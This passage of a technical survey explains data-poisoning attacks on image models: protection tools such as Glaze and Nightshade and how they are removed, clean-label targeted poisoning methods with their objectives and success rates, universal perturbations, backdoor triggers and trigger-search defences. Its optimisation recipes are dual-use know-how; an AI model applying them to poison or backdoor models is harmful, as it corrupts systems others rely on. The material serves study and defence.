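Huang and colleagues wanted to let people post photographs that companies could not use for training. They used photographs of 100 other people to make noise for 50 people in a face-recognition dataset. The trained model recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for more than 10,000 others. Yu and colleagues reduced recognition to 13.6% with synthetic patterns, without using any other faces.

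The protection was much weaker against face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A model can learn from everybody else's photographs how to compare faces, and then compare photographs of someone it has never seen, so verification of the 50 people still worked well. Accuracy fell almost to chance only when Huang and colleagues added noise to the whole training set, which no individual user can do. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that adversarial training also defeats error-minimising noise.

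Tools for artists are aimed at a different type of model, the image generator. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can train an existing generator further on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) introduced a tool that perturbs artwork so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze chooses a target style that is neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it, and makes a version of the picture in that style. It then changes the original so that its features move towards those of the restyled version, while keeping the visible difference below a limit. This is a targeted adversarial perturbation in feature space, with a style in place of a class, so Glaze resembles methods that add wrong-class features more than methods that add shortcuts.

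*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses the same principle for a more aggressive purpose. It shifted the features of images of one thing, such as a car, towards those of another, such as a cow, while keeping the word "car" in the captions. After training on fifty such images, SDXL, a widely used image generator, was highly likely to draw a cow when asked for a car. A cruder attack that paired captions with the wrong pictures needed 500 to 1,000 images. Poisoning one concept also affected related ones, so an attack on "fantasy art" changed the results for "dragon" as well.

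These numbers seem to contradict the finding that a little clean data undoes a poison. Shan and colleagues argue that the poison competes only with clean images of the same concept, which are a tiny share of the training data. They found the word "dog" with just 0.1% of the images in a popular training set, but that is still about 600,000 of its 600 million images. A hundred poisoned images are more likely to matter when a company updates an existing model on a smaller batch of new images, which they describe as common practice.

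The Nightshade paper proposes its tool as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to scrape. Glaze is for an artist who can protect most of the 10 to 20 pictures a copyist would use.

### How long the protection lasts

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They treated protected pictures with ordinary image-processing tools and trained a generator on them, then trained another on unprotected pictures. Five people compared each pair of results. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer the results from protected art half the time. With the best single treatment, the median preference for those results was above 40% for every protection tool.

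People preferred 30% of the images made from Glazed art even when the art had not been treated. Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%, and Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training procedure. The judges were online workers because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that these judges missed, but a copyist's customers might not.

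Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which the project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, describes as resisting a new attack. The page now offers version 2.2. But an update can protect only new uploads, because anyone may have saved the older copies.

Removal has since become more automatic. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to recognise and remove the perturbations, using examples made with the public protection tools. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. Detection alone would let a company discard the protected pictures, which is what many artists want, but removal lets the company train on them.

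Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose image-editing models could undo six types of protection, including Mist, without any information about how the protections worked. They did not test Glaze or Nightshade. In their user study, LightShed failed to restore Mist-protected images properly, as people preferred results from clean images in more than 85% of comparisons. A specialised remover may therefore work well on one tool and poorly on another.

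Pleimling and colleagues also redesigned two of the protections to withstand the removal method. One still failed completely, and the other survived on only 17% of a small set of images. Larger and newer editing models tended to remove protection better, so a picture protected against today's models may not be protected against later ones.

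## How can a correctly labelled training image change the answer for a different image?

Most of the poisons in the last two sections alter a large share of the training data and lower overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the answer for just one test image, the target. In the earlier example, the target is a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants a network to classify as a frog, and the attacker can only add altered, correctly labelled pictures of frogs.

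Shafahi and colleagues did this with a method called feature collision. They took an ordinary frog picture b, the base, and searched for a poison p that looks like b but has almost the same features as the target t:

minimise over p: ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here φ gives the activations of the last layer before the output, and β controls how closely the poison must resemble the base. The search alternates between a gradient step, which brings the features of p closer to those of t, and a correction, which moves the pixels of p part of the way back to b. Like the projection in PGD, the correction limits how far the image drifts, but it doesn't set a hard limit.

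The poison p is an adversarial example for a network trained on clean data. The network's last layer computes a score s(x) = w · φ(x) + c, where a positive score means "frog" and a negative one means "airplane". If the target scores −2, p also scores about −2, because its features are nearly the same as the target's. The network therefore classifies p as an airplane, although it is a picture of a frog.

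The victim now trains on the poison with its correct label, "frog", which pushes its score above zero. The target's score has to follow, because

|s(p) − s(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖

If training raises the poison's score to 1 and the right-hand side is 0.3, the target scores at least 0.7 and is classified as a frog. Fowl and colleagues' poisons have a similar effect on a whole class, by teaching a network to treat faint frog features as signs of a cat. Feature collision instead copies the features of a single image.

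### One poison in a network with fixed features

The argument assumes that φ stays fixed during training and that the attacker knows it. Both assumptions are realistic in transfer learning, where the victim downloads a standard pretrained network, freezes it and trains only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. They trained its last layer to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 photographs and one poison, and ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test photograph as the target.

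The attack succeeded every time, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst. An earlier method, which estimates the influence of each training image, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poison rotated the decision boundary in feature space by an average of 23 degrees. Despite this large rotation, accuracy fell only slightly, probably because the space has 2,048 dimensions and the boundary can tilt in directions in which ordinary photographs hardly differ.

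A single image could not have had this effect on the toy classifier from the second section, because that classifier averages over its training items. The dog-and-fish classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this is why they reached a 100% success rate, and that transfer learning does not generally allow it. They also succeeded against all 100 targets they tried after adding cats as a third class, but that classifier also had more weights than training images.

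### What changes when the network relearns its features

The same attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers. They added one poisoned frog image to the training data of a small, already trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it for ten more passes. The decision boundary barely moved, but the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the airplanes.

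The perturbation had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the correct label repaired it. Adversarial training works in a similar way. When the features are fixed, training can't repair the flaw and can only move the decision boundary.

To stop the network from separating the poisons from the target, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. The poisons made up 0.1% of the training set. They made the network classify randomly chosen birds as dogs about 60% of the time and airplanes as frogs 53% of the time. The rate was 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

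Even in the successful attacks, the boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the network moved the target into the frogs' region along with the poisons. In one case examined closely, the attack failed without the watermark, without the feature collision, or when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. With only one base, the network could learn to resist perturbations of that image. The watermark makes the attack less impressive because it puts a faint copy of the target into every poison. The copy is often hard to recognise, but it brings training on the poisons closer to training on the target itself with the wrong label.

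### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network, because a poison that coincides with the target in one feature space may miss it in another. A near miss can fail, since the boundary may pass between the two images. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target with several poisons. Their method, Convex Polytope, tries to make the target's features a weighted average of the poisons' features:

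φ(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ φ(pⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

Because the score is linear in the features, the target's score is then the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If the victim learns to classify every poison as a frog, their scores are all positive, and so is the target's. Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, some linear classifier can label every poison "frog" and still classify the target correctly.

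Zhu and colleagues tried to meet this condition in 18 crafting models at once, with separate weights cⱼ for each. They retrained only the last layer of each victim network, on 500 images that included five poisons. Each pixel in a poison could change by up to 0.1 of the colour range, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any of the eight victim networks, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more against most of them. When all the layers were retrained, Convex Polytope almost never worked unless the poisons were crafted to surround the target at several depths of the network. With that change, it succeeded more than 60% of the time against victims that shared an architecture with a crafting model.

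Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the search has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the enclosed region. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. They fixed every weight at 1/k for k poisons, which pulls the target to the centre:

minimise over the poisons: Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

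where i runs over the crafting models. The best version raised the average success rate by about 7 percentage points when victims retrained the last layer and by about 27 when they retrained everything. The search also became much faster because it no longer had to find the weights. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights, the more even ones generally did better, which supports their explanation.

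In a shorter run, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons among 500 training images, 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. An attacker may not know exactly which photograph the victim's model will see, so Aghakhani and colleagues also tried averaging the features of five views of the same car and using the average as the target. With the last layer retrained, this raised the success rate on views they had not used by 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

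### Looking ahead through training

A victim who trains from random weights has no features for the poison to collide with at first. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem, but followed only two steps of training instead of an entire run:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀, D ∪ P)
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁, D ∪ P)
P ← P − η∇ₚL(θ₂, t, "frog")

The first two lines train the crafting model briefly on the clean data D and the poisons P. The third adjusts the pixels of the poisons so that this training would make the model more likely to answer "frog" for the target. Poisons made with a single crafting model worked only on that model at that moment in training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 models at different stages of training, and restarted each from new random weights when its training ended.

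When the victim continued to train an existing network, as in the 50-poison test of Shafahi and colleagues, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for MetaPoison to succeed every time, without a watermark. When the victim trained from scratch and 1% of the images were poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. When MetaPoison's images made up 0.5% of the data, they also worked more than 15% of the time on Google's commercial AutoML service, whose training methods were hidden from the attackers.

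When Huang and colleagues plotted the features in a successful attack, the poisons did not coincide with the target or even lie among images of its class. They had been perturbed to influence training, and did not need to fool a finished model. The method can also give the target a label that none of the poisons has, which feature collision cannot do because it gives the target the poison's own label. In one test, Huang and colleagues perturbed bird images amounting to 10% of the training set, and all 20 victim networks classified the target bird as something else.

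### Imitating a mislabelled target

If the airplane were in the training set with the label "frog", it would contribute the gradient gₜ = ∇L(θ, t, "frog"), taken with respect to the weights, at each training step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, looked for small perturbations δᵢ that make correctly labelled frogs contribute a gradient in the same direction. If gᵢ = ∇L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, "frog") is the gradient from the ith poison, they minimise

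B(δ) = 1 − (gₜ · Σᵢ gᵢ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖Σᵢ gᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is zero when they point the same way. A training step of size η along the poisons' gradient changes the target's loss for "frog" by about −η gₜ · Σᵢ gᵢ. If the cosine is positive, training on the poisoned frogs also pushes the network toward classifying the airplane as a frog.

Feature collision is a special case of this idea. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient from an image x is (q − y)φ(x)ᵀ, where φ(x) is the image's feature vector, q lists the network's class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If a poison has the same features as the target, it also gets the same probabilities, so the two images produce the same last-layer gradient when both are labelled "frog". If the victim trains only the last layer, training uses no other gradient.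 The gradients of earlier layers can still differ, and Geiping and colleagues match those as well.

Attackers compute the gradient match at only one set of weights, those of a crafting model trained on clean data, while the victim model passes through many others during training. The match isn't guaranteed to hold at those other weights, but in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned data, the average cosine between the target's gradient and the training gradient stayed positive throughout training. With clean data, the average cosine was positive at first but did not remain positive.

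Random flips and crops during training could also have disrupted the match. Poisons crafted without them succeeded every time against victim models trained without them, but only 32.5% of the time against models trained with them. When Geiping and colleagues applied random alterations while crafting the poisons, the success rate against models trained with flips and crops rose to 91.25%.

Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255. In the same comparison, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, the Bullseye objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with about 600 images (0.05%) poisoned and a budget of 8/255. Crafting these poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison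 would need more than 500 days. Each of their averages covers only ten targets, with eight victim networks per target, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### How much depends on the experiment

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, 2020) suspected that favourable test conditions explained many of the high success rates. They first recreated conditions close to those of the original papers, and feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. They then tested each change to those conditions separately. When the victims used a more common training algorithm with random flips and crops, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both rates fell below 20% when the victims used architectures that the attacker had not used to craft the poisons. Mirroring the target photograph reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7%.

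The choice of classes and the size of the dataset also mattered. The original tests of both attacks had relied largely on one or two pairs of classes, and success rates changed a lot when Schwarzschild and colleagues chose pairs at random. Bullseye Polytope seems less sensitive to this choice, as Aghakhani and colleagues measured a success rate of 41% over all 90 pairs in CIFAR-10 and 47% for their usual pair. When Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the training set but kept 1% of it poisoned, success rose or fell with no consistent trend. Results with the same percentage of poison are therefore comparable only if the datasets are similar in size.

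Some "clean-label" poisons were visibly distorted, including an image of a cat that was no longer recognisable. Poisons are harder to spot when the attacker changes the image less. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels.

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark to compare attacks fairly, using random targets and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker may poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives success rates, including some for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

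| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer retrained, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer retrained, unknown network | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | TinyImageNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Knowing the network matters a great deal, and no attack is best in every setting. The TinyImageNet result for Bullseye Polytope is surprising because the method was designed for victims that start from pretrained features. The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average over three architectures. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of this test, poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture and 8% against VGG11, an older and quite different one. Crafting the poisons on models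 of all three types raised the average to 41%.

The critique mainly concerned the earlier methods, and the later ones have held up better. Han and colleagues still test their defence against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and they call nearest-neighbour detection in feature space a strong baseline.

### Targets near a class boundary

Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images classified as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training set and made eight attempts for each combination of image and class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded on every attempt and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

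They tried to predict which targets are easy to attack without running an attack. For each test image, they measured how often networks classified it correctly over 40 passes of clean training, repeated from 100 random starts. An image whose predicted label keeps changing is probably close to a class boundary. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the images with the least stable predictions and 47% on those with the most stable. A trained network's final confidence could not replace this measure, since in one test it was slightly higher for the easier targets than for the harder ones.

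Part of this gap may come from images that the network would have misclassified without any poison. Xu and colleagues did not require a clean network to classify the target images correctly, and it already gave the attacker's answer in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class that they tested. They removed those cases only when comparing classes in more detail.

Stability matters more when there are fewer poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack made the model classify nearly all dog images as the chosen class, whether or not their labels were stable. With 50, it succeeded on 66% of the unstable dog images and 26% of the stable ones. This pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where the most stable images were sometimes easier to attack than the least stable. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

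They also estimated the minimum amount of poison needed for each target. They found the smallest single training step on the mislabelled target that would change a clean model's answer, then used a theorem to bound the share of poison needed for training to settle at the resulting weights. On CIFAR-10, the average bounds for the easiest and hardest wrong classes ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, or about 20 to 170 images. These figures are not minimums for every attack, because another set of weights might give the same wrong answer with less poison. In the MetaPoison experiments, a single poisoned dog image occasionally succeeded against a network trained from scratch.

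*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on how many training labels an attacker must change to alter a linear classifier's answer for one test point.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (*The Eminence in Shadow*, 2026) studied the thin region of feature space between two classes, where few training images determine where the boundary lies. When they placed five to ten poisons there, the chance that the whole region would switch to the attacker's class rose above 95%. They predict that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of poisons. However, they were designing a backdoor and gave these poisons the wrong labels. The result shows that a boundary moves easily where data are sparse, but an attacker would probably need more poisons if they were correctly labelled.

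## How does a backdoor trigger differ from an adversarial perturbation?

Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor attack requires a change to the test image, so at test time it looks much like an adversarial example. One difference is that somebody has to plant the backdoor, while an adversarial attack works on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction and adds a second, that a trigger works on any image but an adversarial perturbation works only on the image it was made for. The second does not hold in general, because a single perturbation can fool an ordinary network on most images.

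### One perturbation for most images

With a linear score, a perturbation δ changes the score of every image by the same amount, because s(x + δ) = s(x) + w · δ and w · δ does not depend on x. In the earlier example with 3,072 colour values, one perturbation lowers the score of every photograph by 1.93. A deep network's slopes change from image to image, so a perturbation that works on one photograph could easily fail on the next.

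Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v, within a budget ε, that alters a deep network's answer for at least a share r of all images:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ε and P[answer(x + v) ≠ answer(x)] ≥ r

They built v out of many ordinary attacks.

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take an image x. If x + v still gets the original answer, find the smallest extra change that carries it across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
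3. Project v back to within the budget.
4. Repeat over all the images until v changes enough of the answers.

Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255, changed the answers of six networks on 78% to 94% of new images. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed one network's answers on more than 30% of new images. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the answers of each of the other five.

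Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations gave most images one of a few dominant labels, even though they had not chosen a target label. They suspect these labels occupy large regions of the input space. A universal perturbation can thus do nearly everything a trigger does, including sending many different images to the same class.

A backdoor trigger and a universal adversarial perturbation differ in how the network becomes sensitive to them. Training on clean data makes a network sensitive to the universal perturbation, and the attacker has to find it. A yellow square in the corner of an image has no particular effect until training on poisoned data makes the network label images with the square "frog". The backdoor attacker can therefore choose a convenient pattern, such as a sticker, before the model exists. The two attacks also differ in who can use them. Anyone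 who can search a model may find its universal perturbations, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that requires a secret key.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Wang and colleagues wanted to find a planted trigger without access to the training data, using only the finished model and some clean images. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

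x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label t, they look for the smallest mask that makes the network answer t for images of all the other classes. In the notation used so far, this amounts to

minimise over m and Δ: Σ L(θ, x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

where the sum runs over the clean images, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size counts. A ten-class model gives ten candidates. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "frog", the smallest change that turns everything into a frog can be no larger than that trigger. The other nine labels should need much larger changes, so Wang and colleagues flag any label whose candidate is unusually small.

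The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the search for a trigger as computing adversarial perturbations for each label and picking the smallest. The loss has no term for an attacker or the training data, so the search returns any small pattern that works, whether or not somebody planted it. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Lukas and Kerschbaum note that universal perturbations are found by optimising the same loss. They ran the search on a CIFAR-10 model and recovered an "airplane" trigger that looked like an airplane and worked almost perfectly, although nobody had poisoned that class.

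Even when a network has a backdoor, the search may not recover the exact trigger. *UNICORN* (2023) reports that the recovered pattern may differ from the planted one and still activate the backdoor, because networks also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger. An inexact pattern is enough to identify the label the attacker chose. But the main evidence that the pattern was planted is then its small size, and an attacker can choose a large trigger that looks natural.

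### Making a network rely on the trigger

The original backdoor attack mislabels its poisoned images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for it to work. Such images are also easy to catch. With 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ranked the training set by that classifier's loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss.

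They then tried pasting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label was correct. This mostly failed. Even with the trigger on 25% of a class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a frog by its appearance, so it gains little by learning that a square in the corner also means "frog".

Easy images teach the model little about the trigger because the slope of the loss is small, so an attacker can fix this by making the images harder to classify. Suppose a frog's own features give it a score of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. Training then pushes the weight on the trigger with a strength of only 0.007. If an adversarial perturbation lowers the score to −2, the probability falls to 12% and the push rises to 0.88, about 130 times as strong.

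The perturbation also determines how much the trigger must add to the score. If the other weights stay fixed and training continues until the poisoned frog scores 5 again, the trigger has to add 7. When the trigger is then pasted on a clean image of a ship that scores −5, the total rises to 2 and the network classifies the image as a frog.

Turner and colleagues made their poisons by running 100 steps of PGD against a separate, adversarially trained model, then pasting the trigger on the perturbed images and keeping the correct labels. They limited each perturbation's Euclidean length to about 1.2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is more than twice the common limit of 0.5, but the images they inspected still matched their labels. With only 75 poisons, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change.

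To check that the network was relying on the trigger, they removed it from the poisoned training images and measured the loss. The loss stayed high throughout training, although it was low for the same images with the trigger in place. When they poisoned an entire class, the network learned to recognise that class by the trigger alone and misclassified clean images of it. In that case, the trigger is the kind of shortcut that makes data unlearnable.

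Networks trained on Fowl and colleagues' correctly labelled poisons learned to associate faint features with the wrong class. That probably happens less here because most of the training set is clean, and clean data undid most of the damage in their experiments too. The square, by contrast, always appears with the label "frog".

Making an image hard to recognise works less well. Turner and colleagues also used an image generator to blend each poison partway towards another class, which gave blurrier pictures and a weaker attack. They suggest that when a picture has few clear features, a network can classify it by learning a weak association with the trigger, which then fails against the strong features of a clean photograph. In the example above, a blurred frog that scores 0 without the trigger needs the trigger to add only 5, which is just enough to bring a ship at −5 to a tie. As this explanation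 predicts, adding a little random noise to the poisons usually helped, while adding a lot made the attack ineffective.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later reran both versions on CIFAR-10 with a different network. With a poison share of 5%, adding the trigger to test images cut accuracy from 87% to 42% when the poisons had adversarial perturbations, and to 72% when they did not. Doubling the share of unperturbed poisons lowered accuracy on triggered images to 52%. So a trigger on ordinary, correctly labelled images has some effect, but the attacker needs many more of them.

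### The price of a trigger

The experiments do not establish how strong a trigger must be for a given amount of poison. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived this exactly for a Gaussian model like the one Ilyas and colleagues used, where frogs are centred on μ, ships are centred on −μ, and both have covariance Σ. The attacker picks a direction v of length 1 and a strength α, adds αv to a share π of the frogs, and labels them ships. (Since π is a share of one class, π = 1% means 0.5% of the training set.) The attacker later adds the same αv to a test frog to try to make the model classify it as a ship.

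Three numbers describe the geometry:

S = √(μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)
T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)
ρ = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ v / (ST)

The signal S is the Mahalanobis distance from the midpoint between the class means to either mean, and the best clean classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The trigger scale T is the number of standard deviations in a step of length 1 along v. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the class signal, with both measured in standard deviations. At ρ = −1 the trigger points straight from the frogs to the ships, and at ρ = 0 it is at right angles to that line.

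With no poison at all, the attack succeeds with probability

Φ(−S − αTρ)

If S = 2 and T = 1, clean accuracy is 97.7%. A trigger with ρ = −1 and α = 4 then succeeds with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, against an unpoisoned model. This is an ordinary adversarial direction, and a universal one, since the same step works on nearly every frog. With ρ = −0.5, the same strength succeeds half the time. With ρ = 0, the success rate stays at the clean error rate of 2.3% at any strength, so the trigger can work only if the model is poisoned. A pattern chosen without regard to the classes, such as a square in the corner, will usually have ρ close to 0, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

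Next, the attacker poisons the data with ρ = 0. Training on this data tilts a linear classifier's weights against v by an amount proportional to πα, as long as the effect is small. Adding the trigger to a test frog moves it by α along v, so its score changes in proportion to πα × α = πα². To keep the effect constant while using less poison, the attacker has to raise α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

A network that learns features can do more with the same data. Seddik and Seddik model it as a single unit,

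f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

where u is the feature direction. Without poison, β is zero. With poison and u aligned to the trigger, β grows in proportion to πα² and becomes a trigger detector. On a triggered frog, the squared term is itself about α², so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. The required strength now grows only as π^(−1/4).

In the limit of little poison, the strengths needed for a success rate a are

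linear: α = (1/T) √(2κ / ((1 − κ)π))
feature learning: α = (1/T) (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)
where κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²)

For S = 2, T = 1 and a = 90%, κ is about 0.73, and the formulas give these values.

| Poisoned share of the class | Linear classifier | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 5.7 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18 |

An attacker who uses 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger in a linear model and 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. At 1% poison, the limit slightly underestimates the strength needed with feature learning, giving 5.7 where Seddik and Seddik's exact solution gives about 7.5. With or without feature learning, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so the victim sees almost no drop.

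For comparison, the adversarial direction with ρ = −1 reaches 90% at a strength of 3.3 with no poison. If T is the same for both, a planted trigger needs more strength. But the attacker can choose v, and the required strength is proportional to 1/T. The formula for T makes it largest where the data vary least. If the standard deviation along v is 0.1, then T is 10, and the strengths in the table shrink tenfold. (Seddik and Seddik write that directions with a large spread require little strength, but this contradicts their own formula.) An adversarial perturbation also exploits directions in which the data vary little, like the faint number b in the toy example, but unlike a trigger, it needs the classes to differ along them.

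Seddik and Seddik compared the formulas with models trained on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections, including ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. However, they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, so the match is stronger evidence for the algebra than for how photographs behave. For ships and birds at π = 1% and α = 3, the trigger succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it. Some of this gap may have other causes, because the two models' clean accuracy also differed (72% and 66%), although the theory predicts no difference. In a separate comparison, a neural network with trainable features needed a weaker trigger at every poison share than the same network with its features effectively frozen.

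The feature-learning model also favors the attacker by setting u to the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik also trained u, in one setting with 10% of the class poisoned, its overlap with the trigger reached 64% to 95% of the maximum. They propose the slower growth as an explanation for evidence that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, which a later section covers. It explains only part of that pattern, because with an unchanged trigger the number would be constant only if the exponent were zero.

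### When a stronger trigger works worse

Seddik and Seddik's attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Real attackers may not be able to. For example, an attacker might have full control over the poisoned images but later be able to put only a small sticker on a road sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the trigger strength at test time and varied it in training. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose and then fell.

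For one common loss, the squared error, they proved that the weight the classifier puts on the trigger direction has approximately the form

weight on v = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the amount of poison. A weak trigger leaves little trace in the weights. A very strong one is so easy to recognise that a tiny weight is enough to fit the poisoned images, and a tiny weight does little for a small sticker later.

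Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier follows the same pattern. With T = 1 and little poison, its weight on the trigger is proportional to πα / (2 + πα²), which is largest at α = √(2/π), or about 14 when π is 1%. If S stays at 2 and the attacker uses a fixed strength of 20 at test time, the success rate is about 50% after training at a strength of 5, 88% at 14, and 37% at 50. If the test strength rises along with the training strength, the falling weight is multiplied by a growing α, and the success rate levels off instead of dropping.

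A result from Turner and colleagues fits this account. They trained with a faint trigger that changed pixels by 16 levels, then tested with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one nearly always succeeded.

Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. Poisoned images with a weak trigger act much like mislabelled images, which pull the weights away from the true class signal. This pull weakens once the trigger is strong enough to explain the poisoned images' labels. With unlimited data, the pull would only rescale the weight on the class signal and leave accuracy unchanged. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors that do not shrink along with the weight on the signal, so a larger weight on the signal improves accuracy. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 example, these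 errors made up about 20% of the variance of the classifier's score.

The trigger does the most damage along the direction in which the data vary least, which agrees with the formula for T. Flynn and colleagues observed all three effects when they trained a ResNet-18 to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart with 5% of the training set poisoned, although their proofs cover only models that are linear in the input. An attacker who uses a moderate trigger in training may therefore do more harm, but a victim who monitors accuracy on clean data is slightly more likely to notice.

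### Can anyone tell a trigger from a feature?

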